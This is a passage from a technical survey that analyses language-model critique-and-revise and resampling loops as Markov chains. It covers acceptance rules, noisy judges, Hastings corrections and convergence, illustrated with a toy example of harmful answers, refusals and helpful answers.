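However, the loop does not sample from a tilted distribution, because its final mix of responses depends on the starting drafts. In the running example, B and C have equal rewards, so a draft stops changing once it reaches either, and any mixture of the two is stationary. With drafts from the base distribution and the reviser that favours refusals, the 60% of drafts that are harmful eventually split seven to two between refusals (B) and helpful answers (C). Adding the drafts that were already safe gives 57% refusals and 43% helpful answers. If all drafts start at A, the result is 78% refusals and 22% helpful answers.

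The result depends heavily on how the rule treats ties. If the loop also accepts revisions with equal scores, it keeps moving between B and C, and its distribution converges to 78% B and 22% C from any starting point. Reward-only acceptance gives the same distribution in the limit as β goes to zero.

Greedy acceptance can also get stuck on a response that isn't the best. In the earlier example, the decent text can become excellent only if it is first revised into a rough one, so a greedy loop that starts with the decent text never changes it.

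*Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (2025) uses a related rule that weights each revision by its gain over the draft in similarity to a reference answer, or by zero if there is no gain. A rejection sampler uses these weights to decide which revisions to keep for training. The weight depends on the draft as well as the revision, so it is not a likelihood of the revision. A revision that scores 0.5 gets a weight of 0.3 if the draft scored 0.2, but only 0.1 if the draft scored 0.4. In the running example, only revisions of A bring a gain, so the accepted set would be 78% refusals, and the helpful drafts that needed no repair would contribute nothing.

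### Judges that compare two responses

It is often easier to judge which of two responses is better than to give each a number. The standard model of such choices, due to Bradley and Terry, gives every response a positive strength g(x) and makes the probability of choosing x' over x equal to

g(x') / ( g(x) + g(x') ).

Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024) point out in *BRAIN* that reward models usually rely on this formula, with g(x) = exp(r(x)/γ). Their γ is the β used here, so their strength g is the likelihood L.

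Suppose a loop shows a judge the draft and the revision and keeps whichever one the judge picks. If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, this is a valid acceptance rule, which A. A. Barker proposed in 1965 for a physics simulation. To find its stationary distribution with a reversible reviser, multiply the weight μ(x)L(x) by the probabilities of proposing and accepting x':

μ(x) L(x) K(x'|x) × L(x') / ( L(x) + L(x') ) = μ(x) K(x'|x) × L(x) L(x') / ( L(x) + L(x') ).

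Both factors on the right are symmetric in x and x', so Barker's rule has the same stationary distribution as reward-only acceptance, proportional to μ(x)L(x). The comparison replaces only the score, so the rule has the same fault if μ differs from the base distribution.

Barker's rule is slower than reward-only acceptance. It accepts a revision of equal quality half the time, whereas reward-only acceptance always accepts it. For any revision, Barker's rule is at least half as likely to accept as reward-only acceptance, and never more likely. With the reviser that favours refusals, one round from the base distribution leaves 18% harmful responses under Barker's rule and 7% under reward-only acceptance, though both eventually reach 3%. The one benefit of the extra rejections is that the loop no longer alternates when the reviser switches back and forth between two equally good wordings.

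The judge also sets β. In the running example, a judge that picks the safe response over the harmful one 80% of the time corresponds to likelihoods of 4 for the safe response and 1 for the harmful one. If the judge is a language model that answers with a single token, halving its sampling temperature squares the odds from 4:1 to 16:1, which has the same effect as halving β. At temperature 0, the judge always gives its most probable answer, and the loop becomes greedy.

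### Pairwise choices as a sampler on real models

*Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, by Sanborn and Griffiths, introduced this use of Barker's rule in psychology. Participants repeatedly chose between two objects, and each choice set the next state of a Markov chain over the objects. If people choose in proportion to their subjective probabilities, the chain samples from those probabilities.

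Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, ran the same procedure on GPT-4 to find which colours it associates with six objects, including chocolate, lemon and lavender. In each round, a program proposed a new colour, and GPT-4 chose whether the current or the new one matched the object better. Nine in ten proposals were small random changes to the current colour, and the rest were drawn uniformly from all colours. They ran four chains of 500 rounds for each object.

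When Zhu and colleagues compared the results with human data, the Barker chain came closest to the human distribution for four of the six objects, ahead of asking GPT-4 for a colour directly, asking it whether random colours matched, and having it fill in one colour coordinate at a time. It was also the slowest of the chains to converge, while the coordinate-by-coordinate method typically settled within 10 rounds. The agreement with people was still weak. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), the Barker chain's distances were between 0.81 and 0.98. Part of this distance probably comes from the measurement, which spread each chain's 500 samples over 1,800 colour cells.

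Zhu and colleagues state two assumptions, that the proposals are symmetric and that GPT-4's choices follow Barker's formula. Their program guarantees symmetry, which makes μ uniform, so the chain samples in proportion to the judge's strengths alone. A language-model reviser's proposals may not be symmetric. The experiment doesn't test the second assumption, because people's colour associations can differ from GPT-4's even if its choices fit the formula.

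A developer can test whether a reward function describes a judge's preferences by having the judge compare three responses, A, B and C, in pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of B over A, C over B and A over C multiply to 1. If the judge favors the first response in each of these pairs at 2 to 1, the product is 8, so no reward function describes its preferences. A critique-and-revise loop that uses this judge would keep cycling from A to B to C and back to A.

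Language-model judges may also favour the option listed first. Zhu and colleagues randomised the order, and so did *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026), which uses Barker's rule with models that choose between images. Randomising makes the bias affect both options equally, but it weakens the preference. Suppose a judge without this bias would pick the better response at odds of 4 to 1, and being listed first triples a response's odds. Averaged over the two orders, the odds of picking the better response fall to about 3 to 1.

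Choi and colleagues, whose sampler redraws one property of an object at a time, propose a variant for models with unreliable choice probabilities. Their "Barker Gibbs" method prompts the model to choose the more plausible of two values and assumes that it picks each with the right frequency. The variant, "Gambling Gibbs", prompts the model to accept or decline a bet on the new value. This is a yes-or-no decision against a threshold, so the model can always give its most probable answer. If the sampler varies the terms of the bet at random in the right way, the fraction of accepted bets matches Barker's probability. The model still needs a sensible internal estimate of plausibility.

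### Scores that vary from one reading to the next

A judge that samples its answers can score the same response differently each time. The effect on the loop depends on whether it stores the draft's score or recomputes it every round.

Suppose the judge returns r(x) plus a random error, and the error divided by β is normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ²(x), which may differ between responses. The loop then uses an estimated likelihood w, equal to L(x) times the exponential of this scaled error.

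If the loop scores each response once and keeps the number for as long as the response survives, the theory of pseudo-marginal sampling applies. *The pseudo-marginal approach for efficient Monte Carlo computations* (2009) treats the state of the chain as a pair, the response and its stored estimate. Let f(w|x) be the probability density of the estimate w for response x, and give each pair the weight μ(x) f(w|x) w. The flow from (x, w) to (x', w') is

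μ(x) f(w|x) w × K(x'|x) f(w'|x') × min(1, w'/w) = μ(x) K(x'|x) × f(w|x) f(w'|x') × min(w, w').

For a reversible reviser every factor on the right is symmetric, so the pairs satisfy detailed balance. Adding up the weights of all pairs with the same response x gives μ(x) times the average of w. For a normal error this average is L(x) exp(σ²(x)/2), so the loop samples from

μ(x) exp( r(x)/β + σ²(x)/2 ), rescaled to add to one.

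Overestimates of the score raise w more than equally large underestimates lower it, so the errors don't cancel even though the score is right on average. The loop therefore gives extra weight to text that the judge scores erratically. The method needs a nonnegative estimate whose average equals the likelihood, and a score whose average equals the reward does not provide one.

*Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo for intractable target distributions* (2018) states the same requirement for pseudo-marginal methods in general.

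Llorente, Martino and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of Monte Carlo methods for noisy and costly densities*, note that noise added to a log-likelihood multiplies the average likelihood by a constant, which cancels. This holds if the noise is the same everywhere, but they also describe noise whose strength depends on location. A judge's scores could well have this second kind of noise, varying little for plain refusals and a lot for disguised harmful text.

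In the running example, suppose each round redraws from the base model, so that μ = p, and the judge is exact on B and C but has σ = 1.5 on A. The extra factor for A is exp(1.125) ≈ 3.1, which raises the harmful share from 27% to 54%. Lowering β makes this worse. At β = 1/2 the intended share is 9%, but the same errors count twice as much, so the factor grows to about 90 and the harmful share is 89%. These figures assume normally distributed errors, and a bounded score would limit the effect.

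### Storing a score or computing it again

Stored scores also slow the loop down. Suppose a harmful draft gets a score of 3 by luck when its true reward is 0. Its stored likelihood is about 20 and a safe revision's is 4, so the loop rejects four out of five safe revisions. Medina-Aguayo and colleagues measured this effect on a statistical model of a time series. The chain with stored estimates accepted 10% of proposals, compared with 26% for one with exact likelihoods and 28% for one that computed a fresh estimate for the current state each round.

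Fresh estimates prevent a lucky score from lasting, but the loop is then no longer guaranteed to sample from the target distribution. *Comparison of asymptotic variances of inhomogeneous Markov chains* (2013) calls the resulting algorithm imprecise for this reason. The table shows the long-run share of harmful responses in the running example when each round redraws from the base model with β = 1.

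| Error in the judge's score | Score stored | Draft rescored each round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 27% |
| σ = 1.5 on every response | 27% | 43% |
| σ = 1.5 on A only | 54% | 39% |

When scores are equally noisy for every response, storing them is exact but rescoring is not. With rescoring, random errors in the ratio make the loop reject some good revisions and accept some bad ones, which weakens the filter and moves the result back towards the reviser's distribution. If only the harmful response has noisy scores, rescoring does better, though its result is still well above the target.

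Medina-Aguayo and colleagues show that this weakening can prevent a chain from converging. In one of their examples, the states are the positive integers, the target gives smaller numbers higher probability, and the proposals tend upwards. The exact chain converges quickly. With certain noisy weights, the chain with stored estimates still converges, but the rescored chain drifts towards infinity and has no stationary distribution. A loop over texts of limited length has finitely many states and cannot drift forever, but if its filter is weakened, a reviser that tends to lengthen drafts could push them towards the length limit.

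Averaging several scores helps in both cases. If the judge scores each response five times and the loop stores the average, the variance falls to a fifth, and the harmful share in the last row falls from 54% to 32%. The loop has to average the scores before taking the exponential, because averaging five values of exp(r/β) makes the chain less sticky but leaves the extra factor exp(σ²(x)/2) unchanged. A developer who can estimate the variance for each response can also remove this factor by subtracting βσ²(x)/2 from the response's score.

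The loop can also refresh a stored score without changing the target. It scores the current draft again and replaces the old estimate w with the new one, w', with probability min(1, w'/w). This is a Metropolis-Hastings step on the estimate alone, and the 2013 comparison of Markov chains uses this type of step to restore the desired target.

Noise has a different effect when the score is the likelihood. With a pass-or-fail judge and stored verdicts, the average likelihood of a response is the probability that it passes, so an exact sampler targets p(x) times that probability. This likelihood is the probability of an observed event, the verdict "pass", as in Bayes' rule. If the harmful response passes one time in ten and the others always pass, 13% of the output is harmful.

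Random errors in the scores can replace the random acceptance step. Suppose the loop rescores both texts every round and keeps the one with the higher score. If the difference between the two errors has a logistic distribution with scale β, the loop keeps the revision with exactly Barker's acceptance probability, so the greedy rule samples from μ(x)L(x). Normal errors do this only approximately. With normal errors of σ = 1.5 on every response, the greedy loop that redraws from the base model gives 34% harmful responses.

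## Text samplers that include the Hastings correction

A valid score supplies only the reward factor of the Metropolis-Hastings ratio. The other two factors are p(x')/p(x) and K(x|x')/K(x'|x). A developer can look for a proposal that makes them cancel or nearly cancel, or calculate both, which takes more compute.

### Regenerating the end of a draft

A language model writes from left to right, so it can rewrite a text from any point onwards. *QUEST* (Faria, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) bases its proposal on this.

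1. Choose a position i at random among the n tokens of the draft x.
2. Keep the tokens before i and let the base model write a new ending. The revision x' has n' tokens.
3. Accept or reject x'.

Let u be the beginning that both texts share, s the old ending and s' the new one. Then p(x) = p(u) p(s|u) and p(x') = p(u) p(s'|u). For a given i, the loop proposes x' with probability p(s'|u)/n, and the reverse edit has probability p(s|u)/n'. The base-probability ratio times the Hastings correction is

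p(s'|u)/p(s|u) × ( p(s|u)/n' ) / ( p(s'|u)/n ) = n/n'.

The probabilities of the endings cancel, and the acceptance probability becomes

min( 1, exp( (r(x') − r(x))/β ) × n/n' ).

Several cut positions can lead to the same revision, so the full kernel K is a sum over positions. The acceptance rule can be applied without computing this sum, because at each position moves from x to x' are as frequent under the target as moves back, which makes the totals over all positions equal too.

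The length ratio removes a bias toward long texts. Any particular cut is less likely in a long text than in a short one, so without the ratio the proposal's own distribution μ is proportional to n(x) p(x). A loop that used this proposal and accepted revisions on reward alone would give a text twice as long twice the intended weight. With the ratio, the loop accepts an equally good revision twice as long as the draft only half the time, which cancels the extra weight rather than penalizing long answers.

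In the running example, suppose each response has an opening and a body. The harmful answer A and the helpful answer C both open with "Sure", and the refusal B opens with "Sorry". A cut at the start redraws the whole response, while a cut after the opening redraws only the body, which can turn A into C but never into B. If both cuts are equally likely and all lengths are equal, five rounds starting from the base distribution give 28.5% A, 16.5% B and 54.9% C, within two percentage points of the target.

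Faria and colleagues used the method for machine translation, with a learned quality metric as the reward. They drew 128 samples per source text from two 7-billion-parameter models, translating between English and German and between English and Russian. In six of eight settings, the chain gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than independent samples. Edit size mattered in a test on one sentence, where about half of the regenerated endings improved the translation, while changes to a single token almost always made it worse.

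Their main target was exp(r(x)/β) alone, without the base distribution, so the base probabilities did not cancel and the program had to read them from the model. Switching to the reward-tilted posterior left quality about the same and slightly reduced diversity. They also ran a check that few studies attempt, comparing the rewards of the sampled texts with the correct distribution. For this they used a small model, GPT-2, and an artificial reward that depended only on the length of a summary. The chain's rewards were closer to the correct distribution than those of independent samples.

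The chain's main drawback is that it is slow. It generates about half as many tokens as the same number of independent drafts, because the average cut falls in the middle of the text. But each round has to wait for the previous one, and the sampler has to score every proposal with the metric. On one graphics processor, 2,000 source texts took about six hours with the chain and one hour with independent sampling.

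Faria and colleagues also found that the chain often repeated itself. The last words of a sentence are usually predictable, so a late cut tends to reproduce the same text. An early cut regenerates most of the translation, and once the current translation is good, most replacements are worse. With a small β, the accepted changes therefore clustered at the ends of sentences.

### QAlign

Faria and Smith applied the same proposal to alignment under the name QAlign. It targets the reward-tilted posterior, so it needs only a reward and a model that can continue a given text, without access to the model's weights or token probabilities.

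QAlign turns the chain's many samples into one answer by a vote. For questions with a definite answer, it returns the most common one. For open-ended tasks, it returns the response that shares the most wording with the others. The experiments compared it with three methods that draw independent responses from the base model:

- best-of-n, which returns the response with the highest reward,
- majority voting, which ignores the reward,
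- weighted majority voting, which weights each vote by the likelihood exp(r(x)/β).

In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test. The reward model, also built from Llama, was trained to distinguish the model's correct solutions from its wrong ones. Each method could use up to 4,096 solutions per problem. Majority voting improved quickly and then levelled off. Best-of-n outperformed QAlign for a while, but beyond a certain number of samples its error rate rose again, because it increasingly selected wrong solutions that the reward model scored too highly. QAlign's error rate kept falling. On GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in the problems and adds irrelevant clauses, the reward model was less reliable, and QAlign only matched majority voting.

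The second experiment used a general-purpose reward model and Tülu3-8B-SFT, an open model trained to follow instructions but not on preferences. The comparison also included a sister model trained on preferences, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 271,000 pairs of responses. The table shows accuracy in percent with 1,024 responses per question.

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | Average |
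|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| Weighted voting | 53.0 | 85.2 | 46.1 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
| Majority voting | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| QAlign | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| DPO model, majority voting | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

On all five tests, QAlign beats every method that uses the same base model. Its lead over the DPO model comes from MATH500 and TruthfulQA, and the DPO model is slightly ahead on the other three.

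These are accuracies of a vote, so they don't measure how close the chain came to its target. Weighted voting and QAlign estimate the same quantity, the most probable answer under the reward-tilted posterior, and with unlimited samples and the same β they would agree. In the table, they are still eight points apart on average after 1,024 samples, so at least one of them is far from its limit. It is probably weighted voting, because a few high-reward responses can dominate its vote. But the chain can also be slow to converge, because successive samples share their beginnings. Faria and Smith kept the chain moving by tuning β so that it accepted about half of its proposals, which means the sampler's speed helped determine the target.

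They also considered a proposal that critiques and refines its own text. Such a proposal no longer draws from the base model, so the simple rule fails and the sampler has to track token probabilities from both the base model and the reviser. They doubted that this would be worth the effort, citing evidence that even strong models often fail to find errors in their own reasoning.

### A target made from the model's own probabilities

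Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* uses no external reward. Its target is the power distribution, proportional to p(x)^α with α > 1, which gives extra weight to responses that the model already finds probable. It is a special case of the reward-tilted posterior. Since

p(x)^α = p(x) exp( (α − 1) log p(x) ),

the reward is log p(x) and β is 1/(α − 1). With α = 4, as in most of the experiments, β is 1/3.

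Sampling each token at a lower temperature does not sample from the power distribution. Suppose one opening leads to a single text with probability 0.4, and another leads to three texts with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, the power distribution squares the probability of each whole text, so the first opening gets more weight (0.4² = 0.16) than the second (3 × 0.2² = 0.12). Low-temperature sampling squares the probabilities of the openings, so the second gets more weight (0.6² = 0.36) than the first (0.4² = 0.16). The power distribution favors openings whose best continuations are highly likely, which helps with reasoning.

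The proposal again regenerates the end of the text, but at temperature 1/α, because this produces better candidates. The new ending then no longer comes from p, so the sampler has to compute the full ratio. If g is the model at the lower temperature, the ratio for a fixed length and a uniform cut is

p(x')^α / p(x)^α × g(s|u) / g(s'|u).

Every term is a product of token probabilities that the model produces anyway.

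Running this chain on a long response all at once would be slow. *Finetuning with Sampling*, which adapts the method for training, calls a direct implementation infeasible because every step regenerates long texts and the number of steps can grow exponentially. Karan and Du instead build the response in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding each block, they run ten Metropolis-Hastings steps on everything written so far. For a response of 679 tokens, the average length on MATH500, this procedure generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as writing the response once.

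Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after reinforcement learning on similar problems. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems outside that training, power sampling reached 57.3% and the trained model 53.7%. Much of the improvement does not require a Markov chain, because low-temperature sampling alone scored 69.0% on MATH500 and 51.2% on HumanEval.

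The target is useful when the model's most probable answers tend to be right. For the harmful prompt in the running example, α = 4 would give 94% A, less than 0.1% B and 6% C. An exact correction guarantees only that the sampler reaches the distribution its designer chose.

### Cutting at decisions

Accuracy stopped improving after about ten steps per block, but the chain may not have converged by then. A 2026 paper by Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, which shares the main title *Reasoning with Sampling*, gives a reason for doubt. A proof by induction and a proof by contradiction can both be probable, but to move from one to the other, the sampler has to cut the text at or before the point where the method is determined. A uniformly chosen cut usually falls later, so the sampler rewrites only details.

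In the running example, suppose each response has 100 tokens and the first one decides between a refusal and an answer. A uniform cut reaches that token once in a hundred rounds on average, so the share of refusals needs about 126 rounds to move halfway to its target value. If every cut fell on the first token, the share would move more than halfway in a single round.

Zhou and colleagues look for decisions by measuring entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. Their sampler, Entropy-Cut Metropolis-Hastings, favours positions where entropy has just risen, in proportion to the fourth power of the rise. The cut distribution now depends on the text, so the acceptance ratio needs another factor,

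λ(i; x') / λ(i; x),

where λ(i; x) is the probability of cutting x at position i. In QUEST, λ is 1/n, and this factor is the length ratio. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* also writes the proposal with an arbitrary cut distribution. For the entropy rule, the factor is simpler than it looks. The rise in entropy at the cut depends only on the tokens before it, which the two texts share. What can differ is the total over all positions, so the factor offsets the tendency to reach texts that offer many other places to cut.

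To check whether rises in entropy mark real decisions, Zhou and colleagues took responses to the MATH500 problems and chose five positions with large rises and five with small ones. They generated 16 new endings from each position. The number of distinct final answers was 63% of the number of endings after the large rises and 47% after the small ones. Entropy therefore helps locate decisions, but regenerating from a position with a small rise also often changes the answer.

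They also proved a bound for an idealised tree of responses, in which each response contains k decisions, entropy rises only at decisions, and all the branches are nearly equally good. The mixing time is at most proportional to k with entropy cuts and at least proportional to T/b with uniform cuts, where T is the length of the response and b is the position of the first decision. Real responses lack this symmetry, so the theorem explains the mechanism but does not predict how many steps a given model needs.

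Entropy cuts scored higher than uniform cuts for all five models on all four tests, by 0.1 to 5.9 points. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, accuracy was 73.1% with uniform cuts and 79.0% with entropy cuts. Both samplers have the same target and took ten steps per block, so their accuracy would have been the same if both had converged. The entropy-cut responses also had higher probability under the base model, as the target requires, which suggests that the uniform-cut sampler was further from the target. Both samplers include the Hastings correction, which does not shorten the mixing time.

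### Scoring a rewrite in both directions

An editor can change a word in the first paragraph and keep the rest. A proposal that regenerates the ending can do this only by reproducing all the text after that word exactly. *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) instead used a prompted rewrite of the whole text as the proposal. For instance, Flan-T5-XXL was given one example of a rewrite into Shakespearean English and then rewrote the current sentence.

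Without a critique step, K(x'|x) is the probability that the model outputs the revision x' when prompted with the draft x, and the model can compute it token by token. To get K(x|x'), the program puts the revision in the prompt and scores the draft as the output. The full Hastings correction therefore takes one extra pass through the model.

Flan-T5 often returned the sentence unchanged, which slowed the chain, so Forristal and colleagues replaced K(x|x') in the numerator of the acceptance ratio with K(x|x), the probability of leaving the draft as it is. This probability is high when the model rarely changes the draft, so the edits it does propose become easier to accept. They acknowledge that a further proof would be needed to show that the guarantees of Metropolis-Hastings still hold.

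The substitution can change the result considerably. For the reviser in the running example that sees the draft and favours refusals, the loop with the exact correction samples the target, which is 27% A, 18% B and 55% C. With K(x|x) in place of K(x|x'), it settles at 27% A, 40% B and 33% C. This is still much better than the 76% refusals of the reward-only loop, because the denominator K(x'|x) still penalises revisions that the reviser produces too often.

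Forristal and colleagues compared their sampler with exact samples. This requires a target that one can sample directly, so they used the distribution of LLaMA-7B's paraphrases of one 13-token sentence. They drew 1,000 exact samples, 100 samples from their own sampler after ten steps each, and 100 from an older sampler that changes one token at a time, after 130 steps each. The texts from their sampler had an average log probability closer to that of the exact samples. The design is useful, but the test is narrow because it covers only one short sentence. Two sets of paraphrases can also have the same average probability while containing different texts.

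The applications ran ten chains and returned only the output with the best score, which makes the procedure a search rather than a way of sampling from the target. The results were good where the rewrite was difficult. For turning modern English into Shakespearean English, a combined measure of style, meaning and fluency was 0.286, compared with 0.051 for the single-token sampler and 0.245 for the best of ten independent rewrites. In the opposite direction, the best of ten independent rewrites scored slightly higher, 0.329 against 0.320.

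*Length Controlled Generation for Black-box LLMs* tries to avoid scoring the proposal. Its prompt asks for a new answer based on the previous one, in wording meant to make a move and its reverse equally likely, so that K(x|x')/K(x'|x) is 1. But according to the paper, the model may stay trapped in its mistakes without information about the remaining error in length, so the method adds a prompt that gives the number of words to add or delete. That instruction is a small critique, and with it the move and its reverse are no longer equally likely.

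### Feedback on prompts

The closest published method to a corrected critique-and-revise loop revises prompts instead of answers. *Textual Bayes* (Ross, Vouitsis and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt of a language-model system as an unknown parameter. The prior is the probability that a model would write this prompt when asked to meet some written requirements. The likelihood is the probability that the system, using the prompt, gives the right answers on a small data set. The sampler proposes new prompts using TextGrad, in which a model writes feedback on the current prompt and then revises the prompt accordingly.

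The algorithm of Ross and colleagues keeps the Hastings correction, K(x|x')/K(x'|x), in the acceptance ratio. The loop of Zhang and colleagues also revises text after feedback, but it accepts on the likelihood alone. Ross and colleagues treat feedback and revision together as another language-model system, so they can estimate its output probabilities the same way they estimate the likelihood. They use open models as stand-ins when the real model's probabilities are unavailable, and small batches of samples when the exact value would require summing over intermediate texts.

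Both approximations can make a Hastings correction unreliable. To estimate K(x|x') from a batch, one samples several critiques of the revision and averages the probability that each would lead back to the draft. Suppose only one critique in a thousand leads back, but it always does. A batch of ten misses that critique 99% of the time, giving an estimate of zero, and the other 1% of the time the estimate is a hundred times too high. The loop would reject nearly every such revision and occasionally accept one because of the overestimate.

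A stand-in model assigns different token probabilities from the model that wrote the revision. If the difference is 2% per token and doesn't cancel between the forward and reverse proposals, the Hastings correction for a 200-token prompt is wrong by a factor of about 50. *Textual Bayes* runs on closed models, and its ICLR 2026 abstract describes it as suitable for systems that rely only on them. However, its convergence theorem requires the proposal probabilities of the model that writes the revisions.

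The method was more accurate than TextGrad without the sampler, which in turn was more accurate than a fixed prompt. On 30 problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the three scored 15.0%, 11.9% and 9.0%. On questions about scientific papers, they scored 60.9%, 58.8% and 56.5%. The gap between the system's confidence and its accuracy on the scientific questions was also smaller, at 17.7% compared with 21.6% for TextGrad. These experiments don't show how much the correction contributed, because TextGrad alone has no acceptance step and also returns one prompt instead of a sample of several.

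### Keeping the critique in the ratio

The sum that defines K(x'|x) is intractable when critiques are free-form. The suffix sampler has the same difficulty with its cut positions, and avoids the sum by using the same position for the forward and reverse moves. The exact rule derived from the Gibbs reading likewise uses the same critique for both moves.

The reward factor and p(x')/p(x) stay as they are, and the Hastings correction becomes

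p(c|x') K(x|x', c) / ( p(c|x) K(x'|x, c) ),

where K(x'|x, c) is the reviser's probability of turning x into x' after reading c. If α is the resulting acceptance probability, the frequency of moves from x to x' with critique c under the target π is

π(x) p(c|x) K(x'|x, c) α = min( π(x) p(c|x) K(x'|x, c), π(x') p(c|x') K(x|x', c) ).

The right-hand side is symmetric in x and x'. Summing over all critiques gives detailed balance for π, so the sampler is exact.

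The numerator of the acceptance ratio can be tiny even for a good revision, because it includes the probability that the critic would make the old complaint about the new text and the probability that the reviser would respond by restoring the fault. If the critic objects that the second paragraph explains how to stage an accident, and the revision has no such paragraph, both probabilities are close to zero. If the critique has 60 tokens and the revision halves the average probability of each, the factor p(c|x')/p(c|x) is 2⁻⁶⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁸. The reward would have to rise by about 42β to offset it.

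The running example shows how large this drawback is even when critiques are single words. Here the critic labels A "harmful" 90% of the time and the others 10% of the time, and the reviser sees only the comment. There are so few possible comments that one can also compute K in full and use it in the ordinary ratio, which gives a second sampler with the same target.

| | Full K | Critique kept |
|---|---|---|
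| Chance that a harmful draft is replaced by B or C in one round | 51% | 11% |
| Harmful share after five rounds from the base distribution | 27% | 42% |

After the comment "harmful", the second sampler replaces a harmful draft only 3% of the time, although 90% of the proposed revisions are safe. Three quarters of its moves out of A happen when the critic has mistakenly written "fine", because the exact rule is more likely to accept a safe revision when the comment fits that revision too.

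A sampler that keeps the critique can never do better than one that uses the full kernel, because it takes the smaller of two frequencies for each critique and adds the results, and this sum is at most the smaller of the two totals. The loss is slight when the critique is a cut position, because the kept beginning fits both texts equally well, but severe when it is a complaint, because a complaint describes one text and is meant to produce another.

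A developer could reduce the loss by limiting the critic to a fixed list of comments, such as "harmful", "too vague" and "no problem". With m possible comments, the program can compute K(x'|x) exactly by scoring each comment and the rewrite x' given that comment, which takes 2m scores per direction. The loop would lose the detailed feedback that makes free-form critiques useful, and a reviser that never puts a fault back would still have a Hastings correction of zero.

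### Hidden reasoning and missing probabilities

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so the probability of a revision is a sum over all possible chains of reasoning as well as all possible critiques. Keeping the sampled reasoning in the ratio has the same drawback as keeping the critique, because a model is very unlikely to explain how to remove a dangerous instruction and then put it back.

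Suffix resampling works better because it can treat the reasoning and the answer as one text and resample from any point in it. But this requires an interface that exposes the reasoning and lets the model continue from the middle of it, so it isn't possible with providers that hide the reasoning.

Computing the full ratio also requires the probability that the model would write the old draft given the revision. An interface that reports probabilities only for newly generated tokens doesn't supply this, and some interfaces report no probabilities at all. These probabilities must also match how the model samples. Many systems discard all but the most probable tokens at each step. If the old draft contains a token that would be discarded in the reverse edit, that edit is impossible and the exact rule rejects the revision, even though the model's raw probabilities are all positive.

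A developer who has access only to sampled answers and a reward can still run one exact chain, which redraws from the base model each round.

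## Short runs, memory, stopping rules and training on the output

A stationary distribution describes the output of a loop that has run long enough to converge. Most loops stop much earlier. Gallego ran one round per prompt. According to *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026), developers usually set a maximum number of rounds and return the last output. That output depends on the first draft, how fast the chain moves and the stopping rule.

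### One to five rounds

In the running example, take the reward-only loop whose reviser favours refusals. Its drafts come from the base distribution.

| Rounds | A, harmful | B, bland refusal | C, safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | 7% | 61% | 32% |
| 2 | 3% | 70% | 27% |
| 5 | 3% | 75% | 22% |
| Limit | 3% | 76% | 22% |

Different properties of the output settle at different speeds. A harmful draft stays harmful with probability 0.1, and a safe draft becomes harmful with probability 0.025. The gap between the harmful share and its limit is therefore multiplied by 0.1 − 0.025 = 0.075 each round. The balance between refusals and helpful answers settles more slowly. A refusal stays a refusal with probability 0.875, and a helpful answer becomes a refusal with probability 0.35, so the gap between this balance and its limit is multiplied by 0.525 each round. A developer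 who tracked only the harmful share would think the loop had finished after two rounds, while refusals were still becoming more common.

More rounds also move this loop further from the reward-tilted posterior. Its total variation distance from that target is 0.43 after one round, 0.51 after two and 0.57 in the limit.

Three responses are also far too few to show how slowly a chain can converge. Suppose the reviser returns the draft unchanged nine times out of ten and otherwise behaves as before. The stationary distribution is the same, but the factor 0.525 becomes 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.525 = 0.9525, so halving the slower part of the error takes about 14 rounds. After five rounds, 38% of the responses are still harmful, compared with 3% for the original reviser.

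Real revisers, like this cautious one, keep most of the draft. Turning a long answer into a different kind of answer can also take several coordinated changes, such as a new opening, argument and conclusion. If the intermediate versions score badly, an acceptance step will reject most of them. When Geng and colleagues ran paraphrase chains on single sentences, even 500 rounds were too few for a stable estimate of the stationary distribution.

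A proof of fast convergence would need something like a contraction, a guarantee that each round brings any two drafts closer together by a fixed factor. *Semantic Early-Stopping* notes that nobody has proved this for language models. Small edits don't show fast convergence either. With the cautious reviser, 93% of runs would leave the draft unchanged in the first round, and most of those drafts would be harmful.

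A short run still tends to move towards the reviser's own distribution μ. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey, describes a study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs. Refinement mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the source. It pulled translations towards the refiner's own distribution instead of correcting the draft's errors.

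### Accuracy as a chain with two states

Whether an answer is right can be easier to follow than its exact wording. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, use the chain with the states "correct" and "incorrect" to derive a formula for accuracy after any number of rounds. It needs two probabilities:

- k, the chance that a round keeps a right answer right,
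- f, the chance that a round fixes a wrong answer.

If Acc(t) is the accuracy after t rounds, then

Acc(t) = k Acc(t−1) + f (1 − Acc(t−1)).

The chance of spoiling a right answer is 1 − k, so the stationary accuracy, which they call Upp, is

Upp = f / (1 − k + f).

Upp also satisfies the equation for Acc(t), and subtracting one version from the other leaves Upp − Acc(t) = (k − f)(Upp − Acc(t−1)). Each round multiplies the gap by α = k − f, so

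Acc(t) = Upp − αᵗ (Upp − Acc(0)).

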